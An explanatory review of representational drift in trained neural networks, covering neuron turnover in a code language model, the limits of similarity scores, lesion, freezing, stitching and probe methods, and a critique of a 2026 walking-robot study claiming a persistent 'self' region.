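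Much of the drift under replay preserved the arrangement of the images relative to one another. In the last three of the network's four stages, CKA was 0.87 to 0.97 between neighbouring checkpoints and still about 0.68 to 0.80 after 19 further tasks, while the correlations between matching activation vectors fell substantially. Rotating the layer's activations would have this effect. *Coordinated Representational Drift Across the Mouse Cortex* (2026) notes that earlier studies also found that drift within individual brain regions was consistent with rotations.

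The first stage behaved differently, with matching activation vectors that changed slowly but a CKA of only about 0.64 even between neighbouring checkpoints. This may be because the vector correlations don't subtract each unit's average over the images, whereas CKA does. If some units are always much more active than others, that shared pattern keeps the correlation high even when the differences between images have changed.

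### Eighteen tasks in a recurrent network

Si and Qin's second network was recurrent, with 256 hidden units, and learned 18 tasks of the kind used in animal experiments, such as responding towards a stimulus, away from it, or after a delay. The comparison includes only naive training and replay, because EWC and LwF did not work reliably enough here to interpret their drift. With replay, accuracy was at least 95% on almost every task at almost every checkpoint. However, the network's full trajectories on the same trials, meaning the activation of every unit at every moment, had a correlation of 0.59 between the first and last checkpoints.

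Averaging each unit's activity over the trial gave a correlation of about 0.63, while comparing each unit's own time course gave about 0.43. The time course is the closest of these measures to an activation trace, because the correlation removes the unit's average level. By that measure, the units changed considerably more than by the one that gave 0.59.

The researchers then tested whether a network could keep its old responses and still learn new tasks. They returned to the image classifier with replay and added a penalty for moving the activations of the last two stages away from their values after the first task. Stronger penalties reduced drift and left accuracy on the first task unchanged, but they lowered accuracy on new tasks.

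This doesn't prove that drift itself helps a network learn. The penalty may also have blocked useful changes other than drift, and a gentler one might have suppressed drift with less harm to learning. The comparison of the four rules has a similar weakness, because the networks differed in how well they remembered, how well they learned and how far their weights moved. Each additional task also brought more updates, which alone could have produced some of the drift. To isolate the effect of new tasks, the researchers would need a comparison network that kept training on only the first task for the same number of updates.

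### A code model whose neurons never settled

Wilam's study of OpenCoder-1.5B, a language model for programming, provides a test over a much longer run. The model's pretraining covered about two trillion tokens at a constant learning rate, and it has 147,456 hidden neurons of the kind he measured. For each of 169 Python elements, such as a `for` loop or the function `len`, Wilam compared prompts in which the word played its grammatical role with prompts in which it appeared elsewhere, such as in a comment. The 7,373 neurons (5% of the total) with the largest difference counted as that element's carriers.

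To measure the noise floor, Wilam generated every set of prompts twice from the same design, using the same basic code structures in different surroundings. At a single trained checkpoint, the two versions agreed on about 84% of the carriers. Because a 16% difference could therefore arise with no change in the model, Wilam counted only turnover above that level.

Behaviour settled early, but the carriers kept changing. For 16 of the elements, the grammar fixes or strongly limits the next token at some point, such as the colon that ends the first line of a loop. In 20 of the 24 series that Wilam measured, the loss at those points had levelled off by 84 billion tokens, or 4% of training. After 84 billion tokens, carrier turnover between checkpoints 20,000 to 30,000 steps apart was 40 percentage points above the noise floor, and at the end of the record it was still 30 points above. None of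 the 169 sets settled, although Wilam had predicted before looking at the data that most would.

A set might seem never to settle only because the test can't detect settling. To check this, Wilam added artificial settling to the measured series at five points in training. The test detected more than 99% of the abrupt cases at every point, and at least 99.4% of the gradual cases that began by 500 billion tokens. It detected no settling in any of the 338 unaltered series. But it missed every gradual case that began at 1 or 1.5 trillion tokens, so slow settling late in training remains possible.

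### Removing the old carriers and the new

Turnover matters more if the model depends on these neurons, so Wilam removed each element's current carriers and measured how much more the loss rose than when he removed a random set of the same size. The median difference over the 16 elements was 0.06 nats at 4 billion tokens, 0.25 at 84 billion and 0.40 at the end. An extra 0.40 nats (the unit of loss with natural logarithms) lowers the probability of the correct token by about a third. The model came to rely more on whichever neurons were the current carriers, even though its loss at those points had stopped improving.

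At the end of training, Wilam also removed the neurons that had been carriers at 84 billion tokens, only 14% of which were still in the current set. This raised the loss by 0.14 nats more than removing random neurons did (95% interval −0.01 to 0.42), so the old carriers were not reliably more important than a random set. The test covered only 14 elements, so the old carriers may still have a modest role. The comparison with the current carriers is clearer, since removing the old ones had the smaller effect for 11 of the 14 elements.

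About 57% of the neurons that left a set returned at a later checkpoint, compared with 17% of matched neurons that had also been outside the set at the time. Half of the absences lasted 10,000 steps or less. However, no earlier set returned in full, and for 167 of the 169 elements, every checkpoint's set was most similar to that of a neighbouring checkpoint. Individual neurons therefore partly revert while the set as a whole drifts. Wilam interprets this as the model using a changing selection from a lasting pool of suitable neurons.

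The simple diffusion theory explains only part of this. It predicts a steady speed of change at a constant learning rate, but turnover kept slowing. It also predicts slower change for common elements, but Wilam found no such relation. In the one layer where he measured the weights, they moved less than they would have in a free random walk, and the gap grew during training. He thinks the best explanation is a random walk confined to a region of equivalent settings, though he doesn't know what confines it. All of this comes from one training run, and there is no direct evidence that behaviour stayed the same for the 153 elements without a measured loss.

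### Why other studies found lasting neurons

Several studies have reported neurons or features that persist through training, which seems to contradict Wilam. Most of the disagreement comes from counting different things.

Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, studied how Pythia language models choose between "is" and "are" after phrases such as "the keys to the cabinet". They ranked neurons by their estimated effect on that choice and kept just enough top-ranked neurons to account for at least half of that effect. In Pythia 1B, accuracy reached 99% by step 2,000. At step 18,000 the set had only 21 neurons, and 18 of them were still in it when training ended at step 143,000.

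Even here, the mechanism around the lasting neurons changed. In a language model, attention heads carry information from one word to another. Two heads carried the subject's grammatical number to the verb early in training, and a different head did so later. The lasting neurons switched to the new head, so they kept contributing to the same behaviour.

However, selecting neurons by their effect on the output doesn't guarantee that the same neurons stay selected. In *Deconstructing Pre-training*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) ranked neurons by how much they raised the probability of correct answers to 906 questions, many of them about facts. They kept the top 1%, about 3,500 neurons in the 7-billion-parameter model OLMo. Between successive checkpoints, the overlap (shared neurons divided by all neurons in either set) never exceeded 10.2%, so at most 18.5% of each set carried over. In a related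 model that uses only some of its sub-networks for each token, the overlap rose to 44.2%, or 61% of each set. However, the two models also had different training data. The overlaps also have no noise floor like Wilam's to show how much of the turnover is real.

A fixed quota of thousands of neurons probably includes many with nearly equal scores, so small changes can move them in or out. Yao's group kept only the 21 neurons with the largest effects. But set size can't be the whole explanation, because Wilam got much the same result with sets averaging about a tenth the size of that quota. Wilam's sets were still far larger than Yao's, and he chose neurons by their response rather than by their effect on the output.

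Studies that sample training infrequently can also miss temporary changes. Nandan and colleagues tracked whether GPT-2 neurons kept a counterpart in another model, but they compared checkpoints 100,000 steps apart. They would not have noticed if a neuron lost its counterpart for 10,000 steps and regained it before the next checkpoint. Lasting crosscoder features don't contradict Wilam either, because their directions can rotate during training.

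### Separating drift from the effect of a new task

For a robot policy, a single-task control run helps separate drift from the effect of a new reward. Suppose the units' traces at two walking checkpoints, one full cycle of tasks apart, have an average correlation of 0.60. If the correlation also falls to 0.60 in a policy trained only on walking for the same number of updates, the turning and hopping phases may have contributed nothing. If it falls only to 0.85, the other phases caused additional change. This could still be due to the wider range of states they brought rather than their new rewards, because variation irrelevant to a task can speed up drift.

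The two runs must also have the same learning rate at the same points in training. Under the η³ rule, cutting the learning rate to a tenth slows diffusion a thousandfold, so units could look increasingly stable only because the updates have become smaller. Wilam's carriers did change more slowly on a training branch where the learning rate fell, although the mix of training data changed at the same time.

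Comparisons also need to account for the distance between checkpoints, because closer checkpoints naturally have more carriers in common. Twelve of Wilam's elements at first appeared to settle at one late checkpoint because only close checkpoints remained for comparison near the end of the run. Comparing each checkpoint with one a fixed number of steps later didn't solve the problem, because 13 elements then appeared to settle at the last point that could be compared. These false results disappeared only when Wilam required both methods to agree and at least two later checkpoints to confirm that a set had settled.

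High persistence is equally ambiguous, because the learning rule can produce it directly. EWC nearly froze Si and Qin's image classifier, and the penalty on changing activations preserved old responses without improving memory of the first task. Even without such penalties, training can leave some units almost unchanged, because plain gradient descent updates a unit's incoming weights in proportion to the strength of its outgoing connections. A group of units with very weak outgoing weights could therefore keep its responses through every phase because it has little influence on what the robot does.

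## Testing whether a stable region matters to behaviour

A persistence score measures how units respond but not how the rest of the network uses their responses. We therefore can't use it to determine whether a region persists because the policy depends on it or because nothing depends on it.

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, describe two ways to change a hidden layer without changing what the network does. You can add units whose outgoing weights are all zero, or duplicate a unit and halve the outgoing weights of both copies. Eighty added units with similar incoming weights and zero outgoing weights would form a large, stable region with no influence on the robot. The researchers also altered a digit classifier's hidden activations for 1,024 images so that together they resembled a picture of two elephants, without changing the predicted label of any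 training image.

Their theory also suggests that such freedom should shrink when solutions have to withstand noise in the weights. In a two-layer linear network with activations H and outgoing weights W₂, small random noise in the weights adds an error that grows with ‖H‖² + ‖W₂‖². The solutions that best withstand this noise have no needless activity, and all arrange the inputs in the same way. Training that favours small weights may therefore leave fewer idle units, but a researcher still has to check for them.

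### How well similarity scores track behaviour

The standard test of similarity measures against behaviour comes from Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*. They collected many versions of a layer, took the one with the highest accuracy as the reference, and computed every other version's distance from it. They then checked whether versions further from the reference also differed more from it in accuracy. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that the two orders matched exactly. These are their results for BERT, a family of language models:

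| What varied | Accuracy measured | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer and pretraining seed | Linear probe, question answering | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| Deleted directions and pretraining seed | Linear probe, sentiment | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Fine-tuning seed | Whole model, misleading word overlap | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Both seeds | Whole model, antonyms | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
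| Both seeds | Whole model, numbers | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |

CKA did worst when the researchers deleted a layer's directions, starting with those of lowest variance. In BERT's last layer, they had to delete 97% of the directions before CKA registered a larger change than a new random seed produces. By then a sentiment probe's accuracy had fallen from 80% to 63% (guessing gives 50%).

The correlations are much higher for probes than for whole models. One reason may be that a probe measures what information can be read from a layer, whether or not later layers use it. *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (2024) shows that CKA and CCA can be interpreted as measuring agreement between the best linear decoders for two networks. *Does Representation Similarity Capture Function Similarity?* reports experiments that disabled parts of networks, then measured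 the changes in the network's performance and in what a linear decoder could read. Every similarity measure tested was more sensitive to changes in what the decoder could read than to changes in performance.

Newer tests on complete models also find a partial relation. In the detailed examples from their benchmark, Klabunde and colleagues compared networks that differed only in random seed. CKA's correlation with differences in output probabilities was 0.58 for a graph network, 0.48 for a language model and 0.30 for an image network. With differences in overall accuracy, the correlations were 0.27, −0.06 and 0.36 respectively.

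Networks can have more similar activations yet behave less alike. In *Comparing Representational and Functional Similarity in Small Transformer Language Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) trained two-layer transformers to close nested brackets of 20 types. They compared networks of the same width trained from different seeds, using the activations that help the second attention layer find the matching bracket. Wider networks had higher CKA with one another, but their predictions agreed less often on brackets nested more deeply than in training. CKA on the output of the second layer's feedforward block followed this agreement more closely. The researchers had chosen the first set of activations because it was central to the known solution, so even a good understanding of how a network works can lead to comparing the wrong activations.

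There is some evidence that very high similarity scores indicate similar accuracy. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) reports that the probability of nearly equal accuracy approached 1 as similarity approached 1, although nearly equal accuracy was also common when similarity was low. This result concerns the paper's own similarity scores and doesn't carry over to CKA, which stayed close to 1 when reinforcement learning made Runwal's language models better at maths.

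### Three ways to disrupt a region

A lesion directly tests whether a trained policy uses a region. The researcher disrupts the region's units and measures how the robot's behaviour changes. The result depends on what replaces the missing activations, because every common choice gives the next layer inputs it did not receive in training.

Zeroing sets the units' activations to zero. Consider a unit whose activation always lies between 5 and 7, connected with a weight of 2 to a later unit with a bias of −11. If nothing else contributes, the later unit's input normally lies between −1 and 3. Zeroing the first unit makes that input −11, so the later unit never activates. Much of the damage comes from removing a constant offset that carried no information about the state.

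Replacing each activation with its mean over the reference states avoids this. The later unit then receives 1 on every state, which is a normal value. But the means of several units can form a pattern that the policy never produces. If one unit is active when the left leg swings and another when the right leg does, their activations alternate between (1, 0) and (0, 1), while their means are (0.5, 0.5). The mean also depends on the reference states, since an average over walking and hopping may be unusual for either gait.

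Reinitialising gives the units new random incoming weights. The units still respond to the state, but their outgoing weights were trained for different responses, so they pass on misleading signals. This can do more damage than setting the units' outputs to zero, or less if the new weights are much smaller than the trained ones. Reinitialising is most useful when training then resumes, because it shows how quickly the policy can relearn what it lost.

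If zeroing and mean replacement both cause the same failure, an artefact of one method is a less likely explanation.

### What to compare a lesion with

Removing 80 of a layer's 150 units would damage many policies, whichever units were removed. The researcher therefore needs to lesion random sets of the same size and check whether lesioning the stable region does more damage than most of them. *Under the Hood of Neural Networks* (2020) repeated each random lesion of an image network 100 times. Removing a small share of a layer barely affected accuracy, so the study used lesions of half a layer. These lesions reduced accuracy far more for some classes than for others, which is a reason to score each of a robot's tasks separately.

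A region of 80 units in a layer of 150 is hard to match with a control of the same size, because a random set of 80 will contain about 43 of the region's own units and only 70 units lie outside it. A cleaner comparison is to remove 40 units drawn from the region and, separately, 40 from the rest of the layer, repeating both draws many times. The sets should also have similar activation variance and outgoing weights, or the comparison may only show that strongly connected units matter more.

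Meyes, Schneider and Meisen (2020) give an early example in reinforcement learning in *How Do You Act?*. They trained policies with hidden layers of 400 and 300 ReLU units on three tasks: balancing a pole on a moving cart, swinging a pole up on a cart, and swinging up a pendulum without a cart. They zeroed blocks of consecutive units, moving the block along the layer ten units at a time. The order of units is arbitrary, so each block is in effect a random set, although neighbouring blocks overlap heavily.

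Zeroing 120 units in the first layer had no effect on balancing, but usually harmed performance on the two swing-up tasks. A few of these lesions had no effect on swing-up, and some increased the reward. In the second layer, zeroing 30% of the units nearly always caused severe damage in the two tasks with a cart, while the pendulum policy often still worked. Zeroing just units 100 to 119 or just units 270 to 289 in the first layer made the cart swing-up fail, although zeroing most other blocks of 20 did little harm.

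Meyes and colleagues suggest that the first layer handles the swing-up and the second controls the cart. This reading is tentative because it rests on one agent per task. The contrast between blocks of 20 units is more secure because each block removes the same number of units.

### Why a harmless lesion proves little

Redundancy can hide a unit's importance. Suppose two units, u₁ and u₂, both equal 1 when the robot is falling, and a later unit computes ReLU(1 − u₁ − u₂). Its output during a fall is 0. Zeroing either unit leaves the output at 0, but zeroing both raises it to 1. A researcher who zeroed one unit at a time would conclude that neither mattered. The same can happen with whole regions, so zeroing two regions together may reveal an effect that zeroing either alone does not.

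Feedback can also hide a lesion's effect on reward. If a lesion makes the robot lean to one side, the remaining units may respond to the lean and correct it, so the reward hardly falls even though the lesion changed the motor commands. Comparing commands on the fixed reference states shows the lesion's direct effect, and rollouts show how much of it the robot can correct. The remaining units may also learn to take over if the policy keeps training, so the researcher should measure the damage before training resumes.

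### Freezing asks a different question

Freezing a region holds its weights fixed while the policy learns something new, but the region keeps working. This tests whether the region needs to change for that learning to happen, not whether the policy uses the region.

The parameters a researcher must freeze depend on the layer. In the first hidden layer of the walking robot's controller, each unit has 48 incoming weights and a bias, so freezing 3,920 parameters completely fixes the responses of 80 units. For a region in the second layer, the researcher must also freeze the whole first layer, which supplies its inputs, and that may hinder learning for reasons unrelated to the region. The policy can still use the old responses in new ways unless the researcher also freezes the outgoing weights, which fixes the region's contribution to the next layer.

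Freezing the stable region also needs controls, because if the other 70 units have enough capacity for the new task, freezing almost any 80 will do no harm. The policy should be compared with an unfrozen policy and with policies that have random sets of 80 units frozen, on both learning speed and final reward. Even then, finding that freezing does no harm adds little if the region barely changed in ordinary training, since the policy had already learned the task without changing it much.

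### Combining lesions with freezing

Each test gives a different result for the same region, and together they have four possible outcomes. Here the lesion is made after the policy has learned the new task, and "harmful" means worse than the matched controls.

| | Lesion harmful | Lesion harmless |
|---|---|---|
| **Freezing harmless** | The policy uses the region as it is | The region is idle, or other units duplicate it |
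| **Freezing harmful** | The policy uses the region and needs to adapt it | Changing the region helps learning, but the finished policy can do without it |

The results support a stable region shared by several tasks only if lesioning the region harms performance and freezing it does not. For example, suppose an unrestricted policy earns a reward of 100 on the new task, freezing the region gives 97, and freezing random sets gives about 96. If lesioning the region then cuts the reward to 20, compared with 75 for matched lesions, the policy relies on responses that did not need to change. To show that the region is shared, the researcher would have to repeat the lesion on the old tasks.

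If both interventions are harmless, the region may persist only because nothing uses it. Removing it together with similar units elsewhere can distinguish an idle region from a duplicated one. If both are harmful, the region matters but isn't a fixed component, and a high persistence score may not reflect small changes that have large effects.

The results are hardest to interpret when freezing the region harms performance but lesioning it does not. The region may have helped the policy early in learning and then become unnecessary, or its frozen responses may have interfered with the new task. Lesioning the region in the policy where it was frozen would test the second explanation, because removing a source of interference should improve the reward.

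### Joining two checkpoints

Model stitching tests whether one network can use another's activations. The researcher joins checkpoint A's layers up to a chosen layer to checkpoint B's layers after it, training only a small map between them. If the joined network performs about as well as B, researchers usually conclude that the two layers are functionally similar. *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* (2021) promoted the method and found that a network could improve when it received the activations of one trained for longer.

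For the walking robot, with a stitch after the first hidden layer, the joined policy is

a = W₃ᴮ ReLU(W₂ᴮ(M h₁ᴬ + m) + b₂ᴮ) + b₃ᴮ,

where training adjusts only M and m. This exposes a problem. If W₂ᴮ is invertible, the product W₂ᴮM can become any matrix at all, so the stitch can replace B's second layer with a new one. A stitch after the second hidden layer can likewise replace B's entire output layer. In such a small controller, success may say almost nothing about B.

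A more restricted map avoids this. For two checkpoints of one run, the researcher can first join the halves with no map, then with one that only reorders the units and scales them by positive factors. If the join works with no map, B can use A's responses as they are. The researcher can test a single region the same way, by inserting its earlier responses into the later checkpoint and checking whether the motor commands change.

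### When a stitch succeeds for the wrong reason

Larger networks have related problems. Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023), in *Model Stitching*, found that small image classifiers often worked well when a late layer of one fed a much earlier layer of another. They suspected that the stitch produced new activations that happened to give the right answer, rather than the ones the back half normally receives.

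Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) gave a stronger example in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*. They joined the front of a network trained on plain patches of colour to the back of one trained on grey handwritten digits, with ten colours standing for the ten labels. The images used for the stitch contained no digits. Accuracy was 100% at every layer, compared with 99% for the digit network on its own task. Clusters of random numbers fed into the later layers of a network trained on ImageNet photographs also reached 100%.

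Clustering explains these results. If the front half puts each class in a tight cluster, the stitch only has to move the ten cluster centres to points that the back half already assigns to ten different labels. A linear map with an added constant can do this for any ten centres in general position in nine or more dimensions. Accuracy fell when Smith and colleagues spread out the random clusters. A policy with a few discrete actions has the same weakness as a classifier, but a robot's continuous motor commands are harder to reproduce this way.

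A failure to stitch two models is also ambiguous, because training may not have found a suitable map. *Revisiting Model Stitching In the Foundation Model Era* (2026) reports that large vision models can be stitched reliably with the right training method.

One remedy is to train the map to reproduce B's activations instead of the correct answers. Balogh and Jelasity (2025), in *How Not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, compared the two methods on layers within the same network, where each layer should be most similar to itself. Training on correct answers met this requirement for only 64% of layers in a convolutional network and 24% in a vision transformer, while training to match activations met it every time. Balogh and Jelasity attribute the failures to maps that produce activations unlike any the back half normally receives.

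Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2026), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, found that matching activations doesn't fully solve the problem either. They instead train the stitch on artificial images, each made by adjusting random noise until the front network gives almost the same activations as for a real image. The stitch learns to reproduce the back network's own response to the artificial image. If the two networks are insensitive to the same differences between images, the back network should respond to the artificial image as it does to the real one, and the stitch should work on real images too.

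Athanasiadis and colleagues tested this with a front network that recognised images by a coloured pixel added to each one. Under ordinary stitching, its deep layers scored as highly similar to those of a normal image classifier. With the new method, similarity quickly fell to chance, while a classifier that differed only in its random seed scored much higher. They note that there is no independent measure of true functional similarity to check against, and that they studied only image classifiers. The method may also be of little use for the walking robot. If 48 or more first-layer units with independent weights are active, their activations determine all 48 observed numbers, so no other state can give exactly the same response.

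### Carrying a probe from one checkpoint to another

A linear probe can also test what has persisted. The researcher trains it to predict a quantity such as torso height from an early checkpoint's activations, then applies it unchanged to a later checkpoint's activations on the same reference states. If it still predicts height accurately, height is still readable in the same direction and on the same scale.

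If a probe trained on earlier activations fails on later ones, the information may be gone or may only have moved. Suppose a layer has two units, and the first equals standardised torso height. Later, the second unit encodes height and the first encodes an unrelated quantity with the same variance. The old probe still reads the first unit, so its R² drops to −1, which is worse than always guessing the average. A new probe trained on the later activations has an R² of 1. If neither unit encoded height, the new probe would score about 0.

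A change of scale can look just as serious. If the first unit still encodes height but its activation has doubled, the old probe's estimates are twice the true height. Its R² drops to 0, even though its estimates correlate perfectly with the true values. Smaller corrections are therefore worth trying before training a new probe. Rescaling the old probe's output tests for a change of scale, and reordering the units by their matches tests whether they have exchanged roles.

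A probe can fail even when behaviour has not changed. Braun and colleagues trained a linear decoder on a network's hidden layer, then moved the network's weights at random among settings that gave the same outputs. The decoder's error rose quickly. The Pi0 probes also failed on altered scenes, but the robot's performance had collapsed there too.

A retrained probe needs separate test episodes, since 150 weights can fit a small set of states by chance. It also needs a comparison with an untrained policy, because torso height may be one of the robot's 48 inputs or easy to compute from them, and then even random hidden units could make it readable. A successful probe shows only that torso height can be read from the activations. To test whether the policy uses it, the researcher can remove the probe's direction from the activations and compare the change in motor commands with the change from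 removing random directions of equal variance.

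## The robot study that reported a persistent "self"

The walking-robot study of March 2026 combined activation traces, matching, regions, persistence scores and interventions. Jhunjhunwala and colleagues asked whether a policy that learns several behaviours develops a part that stays the same throughout, and whether that part could count as a self.

The researchers explain the idea with two people learning to swim. One has spent decades walking, running and interacting with the world, and the other has only done one task. They expect the more experienced person to learn much faster, because varied experience separates knowledge of particular tasks from knowledge of one's body, such as the limits of its joints. They call the knowledge that stays the same across tasks the "self".

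The researchers predicted that a policy that learned several tasks in turn would have a persistent group of units, clearly separate from the rest, while a policy that learned only one task would have a single large group that mixed knowledge of the body and the task.

### Fifty cycles of three behaviours

The robot is a standard simulated model with four legs and two motors in each leg. A full run cycles 50 times through walking, turning on the spot (which the researchers call "wiggle") and hopping ("bob"), for a total of 150 phases. The robot's body, the flat ground and the physics never change.

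Walking uses the simulator's standard reward, which favours forward speed and an upright posture and penalises effort. The rewards for turning and hopping are:

r_turn = α max(sω, 0) − λ₁ max(−sω, 0) − λ₂‖v_xy‖ − λ₃‖Δa‖² + k · streak

r_hop = β max(v_z, 0) − λ₄‖v_xy‖ − λ₃‖Δa‖²

ω is the turning speed, s is +1 or −1 depending on the chosen direction, v_z is the upward speed and v_xy is the horizontal velocity. Δa is the change in the motor commands since the previous step, so its term penalises jerky movement. The streak term is a small bonus for sustained clean turning, and the other letters are the weights on each term.

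The learning algorithm, soft actor–critic, trains the policy using a second network that estimates future reward. Each phase begins with an empty store of experience, so the policy never trains on experience from earlier phases, and replay can't explain any stability the researchers found.

Each phase lasts at least 250 million simulated steps across 8,192 copies of the robot, or about 30 episodes per copy. After that, the phase ends when the average reward is high enough and has nearly stopped changing, or at 1.5 billion steps. If the policy never reaches the minimum reward, the researchers return to the previous checkpoint and retry with a new random seed, up to twice.

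They completed ten of these continual runs. As controls, they trained eight policies on walking alone for the same number of phases, and others only on turning or only on hopping.

### The largest region and everything else

The researchers built the reference set by pooling one full successful episode from each model and sampling a fixed number of states from these. They linked units whose absolute cosine was at least 0.70 and named the largest resulting region the "self". All other live units formed the "task" region, whether or not they responded alike.

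Choosing the region by size avoids circularity. If the researchers had chosen the most persistent region, its persistence would have been guaranteed. They found that the largest region was also consistently the most persistent.

At each change of behaviour, the researchers matched the units of the two checkpoints and gave each pair a persistence score, which averages how similar the two units' responses are and how similar their co-activation partners are. They subtracted the score from 1 to get a percentage change. For example, if the largest region scored 0.85 and the task region 0.68, their changes would be 15% and 32%, a gap of 17 percentage points.

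The actual gap averaged 16.9 points over 916 transitions, with a standard deviation of 3.1. Transitions were counted only if they came after the 15th cycle, when the regions had settled in size, and if both policies were successful. In the first hidden layer, the largest region grew early in training and levelled off at about 80 units, while the task region had about 60. In the second layer, the largest region had about 30 units and the task region about 80. The remaining units, roughly 10 in the first layer and 40 in the second, were presumably dead. The researchers say that dead units partly explain why the largest region is smaller in the second layer.

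The paper says its heat maps of these results show that weight changes are concentrated outside the large region. However, the maps show persistence scores, which are computed only from activations, so they don't show where the weights changed.

The 16.9-point gap also comes only from comparing neighbouring phases, so small changes could add up over 35 cycles until little of the original response remained. To show that the region lasts, the researchers superimposed the co-activation matrices from cycles 16 to 50, with the units in the same order. The same large block kept appearing, which is good evidence that the grouping lasts. But units can stay grouped while their shared response changes, so it would help to compare the traces at the walking checkpoints of cycles 16 and 50 directly.

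### What the single-task policies showed

The units in the walk-only policies fell into many small groups rather than the single large group the researchers had predicted. The largest group was hardly more persistent than the rest in the first layer, and modestly more persistent in the second. Policies trained only on turning or hopping gave similar results.

The researchers suggest that once walking has stopped improving, further training causes only weak, noisy reorganisation and doesn't refine a stable core. This may be right, but they proposed it after seeing the results. One large group would have matched their prediction, but they also treated the many small groups they found as evidence for a self that develops only when tasks change. The controls therefore support the observation that the two kinds of training produce different groupings better than they support the researchers' explanation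 for the difference.

According to the abstract, the region is significantly more stable than the control, with p far below 0.001. But both significance tests in the supplement use only the continual runs, and they test the gap between the largest region and the other units. A test of the abstract's claim would compare that gap in the ten continual runs with the gap in the eight walk-only control runs.

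Such a test would still depend on how well the controls match the continual runs, because runs with the same number of phases can differ in how much training they receive. A policy that already walks well may meet the stopping rule as soon as it takes effect at 250 million steps, while one switching to hopping could need several times as many.

It is also unclear whether the controls' reference states were equally varied. The methods section describes one shared set that spans all three behaviours, but among the single-task results, only those for hopping are labelled "all-states reference set". If the walk-only policies received only walking states, their units had less shared variation to respond to, which could explain the smaller groups. If they received all the states, many were of a kind they had never encountered in training. A better control would be a policy that learns only to walk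 but encounters more varied states, for instance through random pushes that spin it round or throw it into the air. That would separate the effect of varied states from that of a changing reward.

The choice of threshold raises a similar problem. The researchers repeated the analysis of the ten continual runs with 12 thresholds from 0.50 to 1.00. Low thresholds put too much of the first layer in the largest region, but the gap stayed clearly positive through the middle of the range. It collapsed at 0.95 and above, which is expected because at such strict thresholds most units that belonged to the region at 0.70 count as task units and raise the task average.

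This sweep shows that 0.70 was not a lucky choice for the continual runs, but it didn't include the controls. If the walk-only units typically had cosines of about 0.65 with one another, they would form one large group at a threshold of 0.60 and many small ones at 0.70. The difference in group size could then come from a slight difference in how similar the units are.

### Ten runs instead of 916 transitions

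The main test treats the 916 transitions as independent, although each run supplied about 90 of them. The standard error is then 3.093/√916, or 0.10 points, which puts the mean gap 166 standard errors above zero and gives a p-value of about 10⁻⁵⁹⁵⁶.

The published figures are enough to work out a worst case, in which every transition within a run has the same gap and only the runs count as independent observations. The ten run averages would then have a standard deviation of about 3.3 and a standard error of 1.03. The mean gap would be 16.4 standard errors above zero, which with ten runs still gives a p-value below one in ten million.

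The precision is affected much more. The researchers report with 99% confidence that the gap is at least 16.7 points, but in the worst case that lower bound falls to 14.0. Their test of whether the gap exceeds 15 points gave a p-value of about 10⁻⁷⁸, which rises to about 0.05 in the worst case.

The gap between the largest region and the rest would therefore almost certainly appear again in new runs, but so would any bias in the measurement.

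### What could inflate the gap

Redundancy is the most likely source of bias, and neither the persistence score nor the significance tests correct for it. The invented layer in the earlier example also had a gap of 17 points, although its redundant region had actually kept less than the other units. The robot's region may be far less redundant, but the size of the gap can't show whether that region really kept more than the other units.

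Pooling states from three behaviours could add to the bias, because units that are simply more active during hopping than walking would look both similar to each other and persistent. Repeating the grouping and scoring on one behaviour's states at a time would test this.

Neither bias explains why the largest region has about 80 units after training on three behaviours and only a few after training on one. If that difference remains with better-matched controls, it will be interesting even without the persistence scores. It might mean, for example, that training on changing tasks leads more units to carry the same few signals.

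### A six-legged robot and a robot arm

The researchers found the same pattern in policies with different widths, depths and activation functions, and then in two other robots. For a six-legged robot, they used a threshold of 0.55.

They also trained a simulated arm on four sequences of three to five tasks, such as hammering, closing a tap and pulling out a peg. They trained three policies on each sequence, each with four hidden layers of 256 units, and used a threshold of 0.90. In all four sequences, the largest region stayed more persistent than the rest throughout training, and its size varied with the set of tasks.

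The paper reports no single-task controls for either robot. These experiments therefore repeat the finding that the largest region is the most persistent, but not that task changes cause this. If the gap in persistence comes from redundancy, it should appear in any robot whose policy has a large group of similar units.

Setting the thresholds separately also gives researchers discretion. A low enough threshold puts the whole layer in one group, and a high enough one leaves no group with more than a few units, so a researcher can usually find a value in between that gives one large region and a remainder. Jhunjhunwala and colleagues reply that the threshold can suit the aims of the analysis and that their conclusions do not depend on a narrow choice. A rule fixed in advance would be safer, such as setting each network's threshold to link 5% of the pairs.

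The team also built a small physical version of the four-legged robot. It replays joint angles recorded in the simulation, which shows that a real body can make the movements. The neural policy doesn't run on it, so it adds no evidence about the hidden units.

### Freezing and lesioning the region

To test whether the region matters, the researchers intervened as a policy switched to its next behaviour. In one experiment they froze units from the large region or an equal number of task units. In the other they lesioned up to 40 units in each layer by giving them new random weights of similar overall size. They compared the two versions in pairs that shared the same run, cycle, change of behaviour and random seed. They expressed the difference in performance as a percentage of the evaluation window, which runs from the end of warm-up until performance levels off.

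| Predicted result | Pairs | Median advantage | Mean advantage | Resamples that agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freezing the large region is better than freezing task units | 594 | 1.6% | 1.9% | 92.7% |
| Lesioning task units is better than lesioning the large region | 504 | 0.6% | 2.6% | 91.3% |

Both effects are in the predicted direction, but they are small and the support is moderate. The last column corresponds roughly to one-sided p-values of 0.07 and 0.09, above the usual 0.05 threshold. If the researchers resampled single pairs and took the mean, the differences between pairs must have had standard deviations of about 32% and 43% of the window. Pairs from one run share a history, so resampling whole runs might weaken the support further.

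A second analysis, which ranked the results within each transition, raised the confidence to well above 99%. Ranking stops a few extreme pairs from dominating, so it is a reasonable way to test whether one version usually does better, but it doesn't measure how much better. The ranked result is stronger evidence if the researchers chose this analysis before they saw the direct comparison. The paper's introduction gives p < 0.01 for the freezing experiment, which fits the ranked result and not the direct one.

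Redundancy could explain the freezing result. Freezing 40 units that all respond alike leaves the more varied units free to learn, while freezing 40 varied units removes much more of the layer's capacity to change.

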